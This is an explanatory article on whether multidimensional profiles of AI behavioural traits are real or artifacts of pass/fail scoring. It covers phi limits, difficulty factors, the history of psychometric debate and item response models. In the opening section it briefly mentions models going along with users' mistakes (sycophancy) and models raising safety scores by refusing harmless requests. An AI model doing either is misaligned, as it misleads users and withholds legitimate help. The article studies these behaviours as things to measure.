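# Are multidimensional profiles of AI behavioral traits real or artifacts of binary scoring?

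## How pass/fail scoring can make one trait look like several

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in behavior as well as ability. One model may answer a question about medication doses that another refuses, and some models go along with a user's mistakes (sycophancy) instead of correcting them. Evaluators increasingly describe these differences by publishing profiles, which are sets of scores on several traits. A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, which evaluators infer from many responses because they can't observe it directly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for instance, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) scored up to 192 models on 5,067 test prompts and described the differences among them with three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

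A profile can show what an overall score hides. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, a model can raise its average safety score by refusing more of everything, including harmless requests. Two models with the same total can also differ sharply on one particular behavior, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audits a safety benchmark because of this concern. But a profile is useful only if its parts are separate properties of the models. Suppose a profile lists "plain refusal" and "jailbreak resistance" (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), but both scores measure a single tendency, the first with easy prompts and the second with hard ones. A model that scores high on the first and low on the second then has a middling level of that tendency. A developer who tried to raise one score without changing the other would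 be treating one trait as two.

Evaluators often use factor analysis to decide how many traits there are. The method, which psychologists developed for human tests, infers a small number of dimensions from the correlations among many scores. When the scores are pass or fail, it can yield several dimensions even though the models differ in only one. Psychologists encountered this problem in the 1940s.

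### From a table of answers to factors

An evaluation gives every model the same items, which are test prompts or scenarios, and records the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. The Stanford AIMS Lab calls this table the response matrix in its online textbook on AI evaluation. A judge, which is a program or another language model, scores each response. If the scores are binary, each cell holds a 1 where the model passed the item and a 0 where it failed.

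An item's pass rate is the share of models that pass it, and an item is difficult when its pass rate is low. Pass rates depend partly on what evaluators count as a pass. Stewart and colleagues started with safety ratings on a scale finer than pass/fail and counted only a unanimous perfect rating as a pass. A laxer cut-off could have made their items easier, but not harder.

A correlation measures how closely two columns of the table go up and down together. It runs from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Analysts compute it for every pair of items and collect the results in a correlation matrix, and factor analysis starts from there. The method treats each item's score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus noise:

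$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + e_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on item *j*, the *f*'s are the factors, and $e_j$ is the part of the score specific to that item. The weights $\lambda$, called loadings, express how strongly each item depends on each factor. With one factor and standardized scores, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.40. If no set of loadings on one factor comes close to reproducing the whole correlation matrix, the analyst adds another factor.

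It is hard to decide how many factors to add. Each dimension of a correlation matrix has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for. Analysts rescale every item to a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for six items always add up to 6. A common rule is to keep only the dimensions with eigenvalues above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single item contributes.

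Hardy (2026) objects in *Refactor Analysis* that researchers usually judge whether one dimension is enough from "images of the data", such as correlation matrices, and not from the response matrix itself. The objection is serious for binary scores because the correlation between two binary items depends on both how closely the items are related and how similar their pass rates are.

### How pass rates limit a correlation

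The ordinary Pearson correlation, computed on two binary scores, goes by the name of the phi coefficient. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the pass rates of two items and $p_{12}$ for the share of models that pass both. Then

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The numerator compares the share of models that pass both items with the share one would expect if the items had nothing to do with each other. The trouble comes from $p_{12}$. The share of models that pass both items cannot be larger than the share that pass the harder one. So if item 1 is the harder, $p_{12}$ can reach $p_1$ and no more, and putting $p_1$ in its place gives the highest phi that the two pass rates allow:

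$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

Ekström (2011) derives this limit in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* and gives the example of two items with pass rates of 20% and 80%, for which phi cannot exceed 0.25. For pass rates of 10% and 90%, the limit is 0.11. Phi can reach 1 only when the two items have equal pass rates.

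Suppose that, out of 100 models, 10 pass a hard item and 90 pass an easy one. If the two items are unrelated, about 9 models will pass both. If they are as closely related as possible, 10 will, so even the strongest positive association changes the count by only about one model.

Phi also has a lower limit. By Ekström's formula, two items that 90% of models pass cannot have a phi below −0.11. Many safety items have pass rates near 100%, so phi would hardly show a real trade-off between two of them.

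These are limits, and real items are seldom perfectly related. So suppose that behind each item there is a continuous, normally distributed tendency, and that a model passes when its tendency exceeds a threshold. Hold the correlation between the two tendencies at 0.5 throughout and move only the thresholds:

| Pass rates of the two items | Pass both, if unrelated | Pass both, at a correlation of 0.5 | Phi | Highest possible phi |
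|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 3.2% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% and 10% | 5% | 8.4% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 90% and 10% | 9% | 9.9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The tendencies are equally correlated in every row, but phi is more than three times as large in the top row as in the bottom row. In the bottom row, phi is close to its upper limit, so an analyst looking at a hard item and an easy one could barely tell a correlation of 0.5 between the tendencies from a perfect one.

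The same arithmetic applies when researchers correlate models with each other across items. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) makes this point about models that give yes-or-no answers about their own confidence. Two models can agree perfectly on which items are hard and still correlate weakly if one answers "yes" much more often.

### Six items, one trait, three factors

The effect of pass/fail scoring on a factor analysis is easiest to see when the true number of traits is known in advance. Suppose 100 models differ only in how strictly they refuse harmful requests, and each is tested on six items where a refusal counts as a pass. Two items are blunt requests, which 90 of the models refuse. Two place the request inside a story, and 50 models refuse those. Two are elaborate jailbreaks, which only the 10 strictest models refuse.

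Every model that refuses a jailbreak also refuses the stories, and every model that refuses a story also refuses the blunt requests. Two items related in this way are usually called a Guttman pair (Warrens, 2008, *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*). The data are perfectly one-dimensional, because one number per model (its strictness) and one per item (its threshold) are enough to reproduce all 600 cells of the response matrix.

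The six items form fifteen pairs. Phi is 1 for the three pairs of equal difficulty, 0.33 for the eight that join a story item to a blunt request or a jailbreak, and 0.11 for the four that join a blunt request to a jailbreak. Each value is the highest that the pass rates permit, but factor analysis does not correct for this limit. Dividing each phi by its maximum, which Warrens shows is equivalent to computing Loevinger's *H*, gives 1 for all fifteen pairs.

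The matrix has eigenvalues of 3.06, 1.78, 1.16 and three zeros. An analyst who keeps eigenvalues above 1 will keep three factors, which explain 51%, 30% and 19% of the variance and together explain all of it. If the evaluators could have recorded strictness itself six times, the eigenvalues would have been 6 and five zeros.

The loadings reveal what the extra factors consist of:

| Items | Pass rate | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
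|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jailbreaks | 10% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Two story requests | 50% | 0.82 | 0 | −0.57 |
| Two blunt requests | 90% | 0.65 | −0.67 | 0.36 |

Every item loads positively on factor 1, which roughly represents strictness. Factor 2 contrasts the hard items with the easy ones, and items of medium difficulty load near zero. Factor 3 contrasts the medium items with both the hard and the easy ones. Factors 2 and 3 are difficulty factors, which reflect the items' pass rates rather than what the items measure.

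One can also work out the score that each model would get on each factor. Since the models show only four patterns of response, there are only four sets of scores:

| Models, from strictest to laxest | Items passed | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | All six | 1.96 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Next 40 | Stories and blunt requests | 0.54 | −0.50 | −0.98 |
| Next 40 | Blunt requests only | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.98 |
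| Bottom 10 | None | −1.96 | 2.00 | −1.07 |

The ten strictest and ten laxest models all score 2.00 on factor 2, and every other model scores −0.50. Factor 2 therefore measures distance from the middle of the strictness scale, not a behavioral tendency. Scores on factor 3 zigzag as strictness rises. Strictness completely determines both factors, yet neither correlates with factor 1, because correlation measures only the linear part of a relationship and these relationships are nonlinear.

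Factor analysis treats each score as a straight-line function of the factors, but a pass/fail score jumps from 0 to 1 when the trait passes the item's threshold. Items with the same threshold correlate perfectly. When thresholds differ, the scores are not straight-line functions of one another, and the method can reproduce them only by adding factors, somewhat as one approximates a bent line by adding a squared term and then a cubed one. Three thresholds required three factors here. Ferguson's *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* (1941) argues more generally that the more levels of difficulty there are among the items, the higher the rank of their correlation matrix (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) generally is.

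An experienced analyst might be suspicious of the loadings above, but analysts seldom stop at raw loadings. They rotate the solution, replacing the factors with mixtures of them that reproduce the correlations equally well and are easier to interpret. If the rotation lets factors correlate, as many do, it can give each type of prompt its own factor. The jailbreaks then load 1.00 on one factor and 0 on the others, as do the stories and the blunt requests on theirs, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.11 among the factors. Because the items differ in wording as well as difficulty, an analyst could easily name these factors "jailbreak resistance", "resistance to fictional framing" and "plain refusal". Those names would fit the prompts even though the factors are not separate traits.

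Perfect ordering is an extreme case, but the artifact also appears without it. If the six pass rates stay the same and the underlying tendencies correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier table, the eigenvalues of the continuous tendencies would be 3.5 and five values of 0.5, which is one factor under any rule. The eigenvalues of the pass/fail scores are 2.03, 1.04, three values of about 0.75, and 0.67, so the rule gives two factors instead of the three it gave under perfect ordering. The effect therefore shrinks as the items become noisier, and a spurious factor of this sort may pass the cutoff by only a few hundredths.

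Simulation results are also mixed. *Advanced issues in Factor Analysis* (2013), a set of Northwestern University course slides, simulates 500 test-takers answering nine items that measure a single trait, with pass rates from about 93% down to 8%. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the one at the same rank in comparison data, suggested five factors. The same rule applied to principal components, a closely related technique, suggested one, and a significance test did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.28). Differences in difficulty alone would not be expected to produce as many as five factors from items this weakly correlated, so random noise probably contributed. The slides are good evidence that an analyst can get a badly wrong count from one-trait data, but weaker evidence that every method will do so.

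Binary scoring distorts the factor structure most when pass rates vary widely across items. A later set of slides, Northwestern University's *Psychology 454* (2016), simulates nine items that measure one trait, all with pass rates close to 50%. Phi was again lower than the correlations among the continuous scores, mostly by 0.1 to 0.2, but it fell across all the items, and one factor still fitted the pass/fail data well. The two simulations differ in sample size and in the strength of the items, so they are not a controlled comparison, but the contrast agrees with the algebra, in which equal thresholds lower the correlations without creating any pattern among them.

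In *Cautions Regarding Item-Level Factor Analyses*, O'Connor describes a quick check for this problem that the psychologist Ira Bernstein thought should be mandatory. After finding the factors, researchers compute the average score of the items that define each one. If one factor consists mostly of easy items and another mostly of hard ones, there is strong reason to suspect that the factors are statistical artifacts. The rotated factors in the six-item example fail this check, with averages of 10%, 50% and 90%.

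Failing it does not settle whether there is more than one trait, however, because jailbreaks might both be harder than blunt requests and call on a separate trait. Stewart and colleagues note that when models respond differently to different sets of items, either the items measure different things or they measure the same thing at different levels of difficulty. Telling these apart takes a method that accounts for difficulty explicitly, such as an item response model, which gives the probability of passing each item as a function of the trait.

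### Three things that "the traits are real" can mean

The weakest claim is that more than one dimension is needed to describe the data. It applies to a particular pool of models and set of items, and it doesn't specify what the dimensions are. Binary scoring can produce false evidence for this claim. In the six-item example, the correlation matrix needs three dimensions but the response matrix needs only one, so an analyst who counts dimensions from the correlations will include extra ones created by the scoring.

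A stronger claim is that the dimensions match the traits in the profile. Stewart and colleagues distinguish between a construct, the attribute that evaluators intend to measure, and a latent dimension, the statistical axis that they estimate to represent it. They also adopt a standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, also taught in the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* chapter, under which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the responses. A factor can be a real dimension of the scores without meeting this standard. Suppose one judge scores half the items and a more lenient judge scores the other half, and the lenience depends on a model's writing style. The two halves may then form separate factors. Evaluators would need both factors to describe the scores, but they would probably name them after the topics of the prompts.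 Psychometricians call a factor produced by the measurement procedure a method factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their own factor names as summaries of loading patterns, "not necessarily validated constructs".

For a developer, the most important claim is that the traits can change independently, so that training could make a model more truthful without making it stricter. Correlations across a pool of finished models are poor evidence for or against this. If every company that trains hard for truthfulness also trains hard for refusal, the two will be correlated across the pool and look like one dimension, even though a developer could change either of them alone. Two dimensions can also be distinct across the pool but shift together whenever anyone retrains a model. Testing whether traits are independent requires changing one and measuring the other.

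Artifacts of binary scoring affect these two stronger claims only by undermining the weakest one. If a factor merely separates easy items from hard ones, it doesn't correspond to a trait that could be named or trained separately, and any argument based on it loses its support. But correcting the artifact cannot establish either stronger claim. An analyst who accounts for difficulty and still needs three dimensions has shown that the models differ in three ways on those items, but must still show what those ways are and whether a developer could change one without changing the others.

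## Difficulty factors in human testing, 1941 to 1991

In April 1941 the psychologist J. P. Guilford published a factor analysis of the Seashore test of pitch discrimination, in which listeners hear two tones and judge which is higher. The ten subtests differ only in how far apart the tones are, from 30 cycles per second in the easiest to 0.5 in the hardest. Guilford found three factors, though one might expect a single factor for how keen a person's ear is. Loadings on the largest factor fell steadily as the subtests got harder, while the other two factors were strongest for tones 2 to 5 and 5 to 12 cycles apart. Guilford could not explain the factors but accepted the hypothesis that they were distinct abilities.

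Six months later Ferguson published the argument that more levels of difficulty generally mean more factors, without referring directly to Guilford. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, connected the two papers and interpreted Guilford's factors as three difficulty levels of one ability. Bond found it hard to believe that people have three separate abilities for telling apart tones within so narrow a range, but did not reanalyze the data. McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, had been more cautious, listing the Seashore result as a possible case of easy and hard tasks that really do differ in kind.

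Ferguson suggested building test batteries from tests of roughly equal difficulty, which would make the factors easier to interpret. But a test whose items are all equally hard provides little information about people whose ability is far above or below that level.

### Changing the correlation coefficient

Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, considered varied difficulty both desirable and practically unavoidable, so they questioned the definition of homogeneity instead. Factor analysts had called a set of items homogeneous if its correlation matrix had rank 1 (a single factor). Wherry and Gaylord objected that items can be alike in content but differ in difficulty, and that the definition did not specify which correlation to use. Any coefficient is suitable if the items are alike in both respects. If they are alike only in content, phi produces extra factors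 that reflect difficulty, and only the tetrachoric correlation reveals the common content.

A tetrachoric correlation estimates how two continuous, normally distributed tendencies correlate from their pass/fail versions alone. For the item pairs tabulated earlier, it is 0.5 in every row, whatever the pass rates. Wherry and Gaylord recommended it for all factor analysis. They saw no reason to use factor analysis to recover difficulty when one can count the passes.

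The problem also affects scores with many values. Gaviria Soto (1990), in *Factores de dificultad en el análisis de ítems*, retells an example from Wherry and Gaylord in which a highly reliable test of one trait is split by item difficulty into an easy half and a hard half. Anyone who misses a point on the easy half will score zero on the hard half. On a graph of one half against the other, the points therefore run along one edge and then turn a corner, so a straight line fits them badly. Averaging items into subscores doesn't remove the artifact if the subscores differ in difficulty. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* (1944) reached a similar result algebraically for whole tests and offered a transformation of the covariances to remove the spurious factor.

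Carroll (1945), in *The Effect of Difficulty and Chance Success on Correlations between Items*, also favored tetrachorics but saw that guessing distorts correlations too. If people's knowledge were perfectly ordered and nobody guessed, every tetrachoric correlation would be 1. If they instead guessed at random among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, two easy items that 90% of people know would have a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.94, and two hard items that 10% know would have one of about 0.37. An easy item and a hard one would correlate at little more than 0.1, whereas a single factor would require about 0.59. An analyst who switched from phi to tetrachorics would still find a factor separating the easy items from the hard ones.

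Carroll proposed correcting each two-by-two table of passes and failures for guessing before computing the correlation. The correction matters for Guilford's data because a listener who hears no difference between two tones will still be right about half the time.

### Straight lines through curved responses

McDonald thought the dispute had come to focus on finding the correlation coefficient with the best properties rather than on the linear equations of factor analysis. Others had already attributed difficulty factors to nonlinear relationships, and McDonald worked out how those relationships produce the factors.

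Suppose that one trait, $\theta$, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Behind each item is a tendency $y = r\theta + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,e$, where $e$ is normally distributed noise and $r$ is the tendency's loading on the trait. A person passes when $y$ exceeds the item's threshold $t$, so a hard item has a positive $t$ and an easy one a negative $t$. The probability of passing at a given level of the trait is

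$$P(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\theta - t}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This S-shaped curve is the normal ogive. One can rewrite it as the pass rate $p$ plus a straight line, a parabola and higher terms, choosing the terms so that none of them correlates with any other across the population:

$$P(\theta) = p + n(t)\left[\,r\,\theta \;+\; \frac{r^2 t}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\theta^2-1}{\sqrt{2}} \;+\; \dots\right]$$

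Here $n(t)$ is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. Each coefficient is the average, over everyone, of the pass/fail score times the corresponding term. The straight line's term is $\theta$, which averages $ry$ among people with a given $y$. Averaging $y$ over the population, with those who fail counted as zero, gives $n(t)$, so the coefficient is $r\,n(t)$. The parabola's term is $(\theta^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ standardizes it. The average of $\theta^2-1$ among people with a given $y$ is $r^2(y^2-1)$. Averaging $y^2-1$ over the population in the same way gives $t\,n(t)$, so the coefficient is $r^2 t\,n(t)/\sqrt{2}$.

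The variables $\theta$ and $(\theta^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$ are uncorrelated but not independent, like the factors in the six-item example. McDonald points out that linear factor analysis requires only that factors be uncorrelated. It can therefore treat the straight line and the parabola as two factors, with loadings proportional to $r$ and to $r^2t/\sqrt{2}$.

For an item with $r = 0.7$ and $t = 1.28$, which 10% of people pass, the two quantities are 0.70 and 0.44, a ratio of about 0.63. Multiplying both by $n(t)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ turns them into loadings for standardized pass/fail scores. The table does this for five items with $r = 0.7$ and adds the next term, a cubic:

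| Pass rate | Threshold $t$ | Linear loading | Quadratic loading | Cubic loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.28 | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.05 |
| 70% | −0.52 | 0.53 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The quadratic loading changes sign between easy and hard items and is zero at a pass rate of 50%. Factor 2 in the earlier six-item example had this pattern, and factor 3 had the signs of the cubic column. The quadratic sign changes because the parabola captures how the S-curve bends where most people are. On an easy item most people are near the top, where the curve flattens as the trait increases, and on a hard item they are near the bottom, where it steepens.

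Guessing raises the pass rate at which an item's quadratic loading crosses zero. When McDonald gives the curve a minimum pass probability to allow for guessing, every term after the first shrinks by the same factor, so the quadratic loading is still zero for an item that half the people would pass without guessing. The observed pass rate for that item is 62.5% with four answer options and 75% with two.

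Unequal difficulty alone does not create the extra factor. Suppose a population has three equal groups, weak, middling and strong, which pass every easy item with probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%, and every hard item with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. The average pass rates are far apart, at 80% and 20%, but the probability of passing rises in a straight line from group to group for both kinds of item. Phi is about 0.04 for every pair of items, regardless of difficulty, so one factor is enough. But the probability of passing cannot keep rising or falling in a straight line indefinitely, because it is limited to between 0 and 1, so an item that discriminates strongly over a wide range of the trait must have a curved response.

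Gaviria Soto lists the conclusions of McDonald and Ahlawat's 1974 paper on difficulty factors in binary data. If responses are linear in the trait, no difficulty factors appear, whatever the coefficient. If responses follow a parabola or a normal ogive, linear factor analysis produces a spurious factor. But a factor whose loadings track item difficulty need not be spurious, and ordinary factor analysis cannot show whether it is.

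To distinguish a difficulty factor from a second trait, one has to fit the curve relating scores to the trait. McDonald did this with scores from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. A linear analysis gave a second factor whose loadings were a straight-line function of the average scores, as expected of a difficulty factor. A model with one trait and a quadratic term explained the same factor as curvature. This is better evidence of a difficulty factor than a match between loadings and difficulty alone.

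Adding more items makes the artifact easier to mistake for a finding. In the earlier example of six items whose tendencies correlated at 0.5, the second eigenvalue barely passed the usual cutoff of 1. With sixty items in the same proportions, three eigenvalues pass it, at about 13.9, 3.7 and 1.2, even though there is still only one trait. Testing more people would not remove the extra factors, because these are the values for an unlimited population.

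### The case for phi

Some researchers looked for difficulty factors and did not find them. Dingman compared phi coefficients with tetrachorics in 1958 and concluded that the results disproved Ferguson's theory. In the same year, Comrey and Levonian obtained as many factors with tetrachorics as with phi, and concluded that phi had been much maligned. McDonald, who describes both studies, replied that the early arguments had assumed perfectly ordered items, like those in the six-item example. The items in these studies may have been far from perfectly ordered.

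The formula for the quadratic loading supports this reply. The loading depends on the square of $r$, so its contribution to the correlation between two items depends on the fourth power. If $r$ falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the contribution for two items with pass rates of 10% drops from 0.067 to 0.004. With 100 test-takers, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.1. A difficulty factor among weakly related items would therefore probably be too small to detect, and failing to find one doesn't refute the theory. Difficulty is also a poor explanation for a large extra factor among items that barely correlate.

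A stronger argument for phi was that tetrachoric correlations can fail in practice. Suppose 100 people answer two items with pass rates of 90% and 10%, and the underlying tendencies to pass them correlate at 0.5. Fewer than one person in a thousand will pass the hard item and fail the easy one. In about 93 of 100 such samples nobody does, and the usual estimate of the tetrachoric correlation is then 1.

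Analysts also estimate each tetrachoric correlation separately, so the results can be inconsistent. If item A correlates at 0.9 with item B, and B correlates at 0.9 with C, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. Separate estimates can violate this limit, and no set of variables could have correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. A table with those values has a negative eigenvalue, which would mean a dimension with negative variance. McDonald mentions negative eigenvalues and loadings that are not real numbers as known problems. Gaviria Soto adds that tetrachorics produce many Heywood cases, solutions in which the factors supposedly explain more than 100% of an item's variance. Phi avoids impossible matrices as long as every person has answered every item, because it is an ordinary correlation computed on actual scores.

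So phi was the more stable coefficient in small samples, but its factors could still be wrong. In the sixty-item example above, the phi matrix has no sampling error or negative eigenvalues, yet it gives two factors too many.

### One model with two names

By the 1980s psychometricians had two traditions for modeling the curved relation between a trait and the chance of passing an item. Factor analysts assumed that each response came from a normally distributed tendency cut at a threshold, while item response theorists modeled the probability of passing directly. In 1987 Takane and de Leeuw proved, in *On the Relationship between Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*, that the two models are the same when the curve is a normal ogive with a difficulty and a slope for each item. Averaged over the unknown trait levels, both assign the same probability to any set of responses.

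With a single trait, a loading $r$ and threshold $t$ correspond to a slope of $r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and a difficulty of $t/r$. The item with $r = 0.7$ and $t = 1.28$ has a slope of 0.98 and a difficulty of 1.83, so a person needs a trait level 1.83 standard deviations above average to have an even chance of passing. If analysts from the two traditions fit this model to the same data but report different numbers of traits, they must have estimated the model differently or chosen the number of traits differently, because their assumptions are identical.

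Many researchers went on using cruder methods. In *Methodology Review* (1985), Hattie surveyed indices for deciding whether a test measures one thing. He complained that most people who proposed an index gave no rationale for it, and that hardly anyone had tried the indices on data with a known number of dimensions. One rule required the first component to explain at least 40% of the variance. In the sixty-item example it explains 23%, so the rule would reject a test that measures exactly one trait. Bernstein and Teng warned in 1989 that analyzing categorized items can give spurious evidence of several dimensions. Principal components analysis, which many statistical packages run by default, is especially prone to this when scores bunch toward one end of the scale.

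Hattie thought the most useful approach was to fit an item response model with two or three parameters per item and examine what it leaves unexplained. But a good fit with one trait doesn't show that the items are alike in content. Hattie describes ten items that test ten different abilities, each at the level of a different school grade, and ten children, one average child from each grade. The children would very probably pass the items in perfect order, because older children can do everything that younger ones can and more. The single dimension is real for that group and could reasonably be called development. Among children of the same age, the ten abilities might form more than one dimension.

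By the end of the 1980s, psychometricians agreed that counting traits from pass/fail scores requires modeling the curve that relates each item to the trait, but they had not settled how best to estimate such a model from few people. The most complete method uses each person's whole pattern of answers, but the number of possible patterns doubles with every item. Gaviria Soto puts the practical limit of an early version at 10 to 15 items. Fifteen items already allow 32,768 patterns, of which 100 people can show at most 100. Christoffersson in 1975 and Muthén in 1978 used only the pass rates of single items and pairs. Their methods lost little information but still could not handle more than 20 or 25 items. In 1981, Bock and Aitkin published a more practical way of using whole patterns, which became the basis of a computer program called TESTFACT. But when nobody in a sample passes the hard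 item and fails the easy one, the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the two items are strongly or perfectly related, whichever method they use.

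## What tetrachoric correlations, item response models and parallel analysis can settle

Tetrachoric correlations and item response models are both meant to correct for the effects of pass/fail scoring. A tetrachoric correlation covers one pair of items at a time, while an item response model covers the whole response matrix. Parallel analysis helps the analyst decide how many factors are too large to be due to chance. Most studies need both a correction for scoring and a rule for choosing the number of factors, since a bad rule can give the wrong number even when the correction is good.

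### From four counts to a correlation

Suppose 1,000 models answer two items. Of these, 500 pass the first item, 100 pass the second, and 84 pass both. Analysts usually estimate a tetrachoric correlation from such counts in two steps, which Debelak and Tran (2016) describe in *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality*. The analyst first assumes that the tendency to pass each item is normally distributed and uses the pass rates to set the thresholds. Half of a standard normal distribution lies above 0 and 10% lies above 1.28, so those are the two thresholds. The analyst then holds the thresholds fixed and finds the correlation between the two tendencies that makes the observed counts most probable. About 50 models would pass both items if the tendencies were unrelated, and 100 would if they were perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.5 gives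 84, so 0.5 is the estimate.

With fewer models, one more model passing both items can change the estimate a lot. With 100 models and the same pass rates, the estimate is 0.29 if 7 models pass both items, 0.44 if 8 do, 0.61 if 9 do and 1.00 if 10 do.

Tetrachoric correlations remove the systematic effect of item difficulty, but their random error still depends on the pass rates. For two unrelated continuous scores and 100 models, the standard error of an ordinary correlation is about 0.10. For a tetrachoric correlation it is about 0.16 if half the models pass each item, and roughly 0.29 if 10% do. Tucker, Humphreys and Roznowski (1986), in *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items*, warn that these errors become more uneven as the items' difficulties spread out.

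The estimate also depends on the assumption that the two tendencies follow a joint normal distribution, a dependence that Grønneberg, Moss and Foldnes analyzed in 2020. A two-by-two table contains three independent numbers, and the calculation uses all three to estimate two thresholds and a correlation, so none is left to test the assumption. If half the models pass each of two items and a third pass both, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5. But if each tendency is normal on its own and the two can be related in any way, the same counts are compatible with correlations from about −0.7 to 0.97. The counts don't rule out the low end, although it would require an implausible population. Models that pass only one item would have to be extreme in opposite directions on the two tendencies, and all the others close to average.

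Traits may not be normally distributed across language models, because models come in families. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba. If one developer's models are mostly strict and another's mostly lax, the distribution of strictness may have two peaks instead of one.

### When the correlation matrix is unusable

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) faced most of these problems at once in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They tested whether the subject scores in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas, measure separate abilities. After dropping questions that every model got wrong and models with many missing answers, they had 29 models and 428 multiple-choice questions.

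Those items form 91,378 pairs, and the correlation for each pair is estimated from only 29 models. On average, about 5 of the 29 models (17%) passed an item. If 5 models pass each of two unrelated items, there is still a 36% chance that no model passes both, and the uncorrected tetrachoric estimate is then −1. The resulting matrix had negative eigenvalues, and Sharma and colleagues abandoned a standard factor analysis because its fit measures would have been invalid.

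One remedy is to smooth the matrix, which means replacing it with a nearby one that real variables could have. A common method raises the negative eigenvalues to zero or slightly above, rebuilds the matrix and rescales it. Applied to the impossible set of correlations in the last section (0.9, 0.9 and 0.2), this gives 0.78, 0.78 and 0.23, so smoothing alone has lowered two of the correlations by 0.12. Other methods make different changes. In simulations, Debelak and Tran got some of their most accurate factor counts from smoothed matrices, so smoothing can work, but a factor that appears only after one kind of smoothing deserves suspicion.

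A single item with little variation can make the analysis unstable. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Turkish Version of the Induction Compliance Checklist*, a 2026 study of children's behavior before anesthesia, one item had 96.7% to 98.4% of its ratings at the lowest value. The matrix had negative eigenvalues, and a parallel analysis that had suggested three factors was unstable. The researchers kept one factor, partly because the checklist was based on a one-factor theory. Items like this are common in safety evaluations, where nearly every model may refuse the bluntest requests.

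### Modeling the responses directly

An item response model predicts the responses themselves, so it doesn't need a correlation matrix. In the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, the probability that model *m* passes item *j* is

$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's level of the trait. The difficulty $b_j$ is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the slope $a_j$, also called discrimination, is how sharply that chance rises around that level. The curve is almost the same as the normal ogive. A simpler version, the 1PL, gives every item the same slope, and the 3PL adds a minimum pass probability for each item.

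The multidimensional version (MIRT) lets a response depend on several traits:

$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma\big(a_{j1}\theta_{m1}+a_{j2}\theta_{m2}+\dots+d_j\big)$$

The constant $d_j$ sets the item's overall difficulty, and the item has a separate slope for each trait. A high level of one trait can make up for a low level of another. Because every item has its own difficulty and curve, differences in pass rates no longer require extra dimensions.

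To count traits, an analyst fits the model with one dimension, then two, then three, and compares the fits. An extra dimension almost always brings the model closer to the data used to fit it, because it adds slopes that can also adapt to noise. Two standard criteria subtract a penalty for this:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,\qquad \text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of language models and *L* is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed responses. A lower AIC or BIC is better. The two criteria can disagree widely when items far outnumber language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted MIRT to 134 language models and 5,055 items, so a third dimension added 5,053 slopes. AIC would favor adding them if $\ln L$ rose by more than 5,053, while BIC required a rise of more than about 12,400. The actual rise lay between the two,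 so AIC favored the third dimension and BIC did not.

Held-out prediction replaces the penalty with a test. The analyst estimates the item parameters from, for example, four-fifths of the models, then computes how probable the remaining models' responses are under those parameters. Slopes fitted to noise will predict these responses badly. The test works only if the held-out models are unrelated to the ones used for estimation, and the pool of 192 includes both gpt-4o-mini and a dated release of gpt-4o-mini. Unless the analyst puts related models on the same side of the split, a shared quirk can improve the prediction and look like a general trait.

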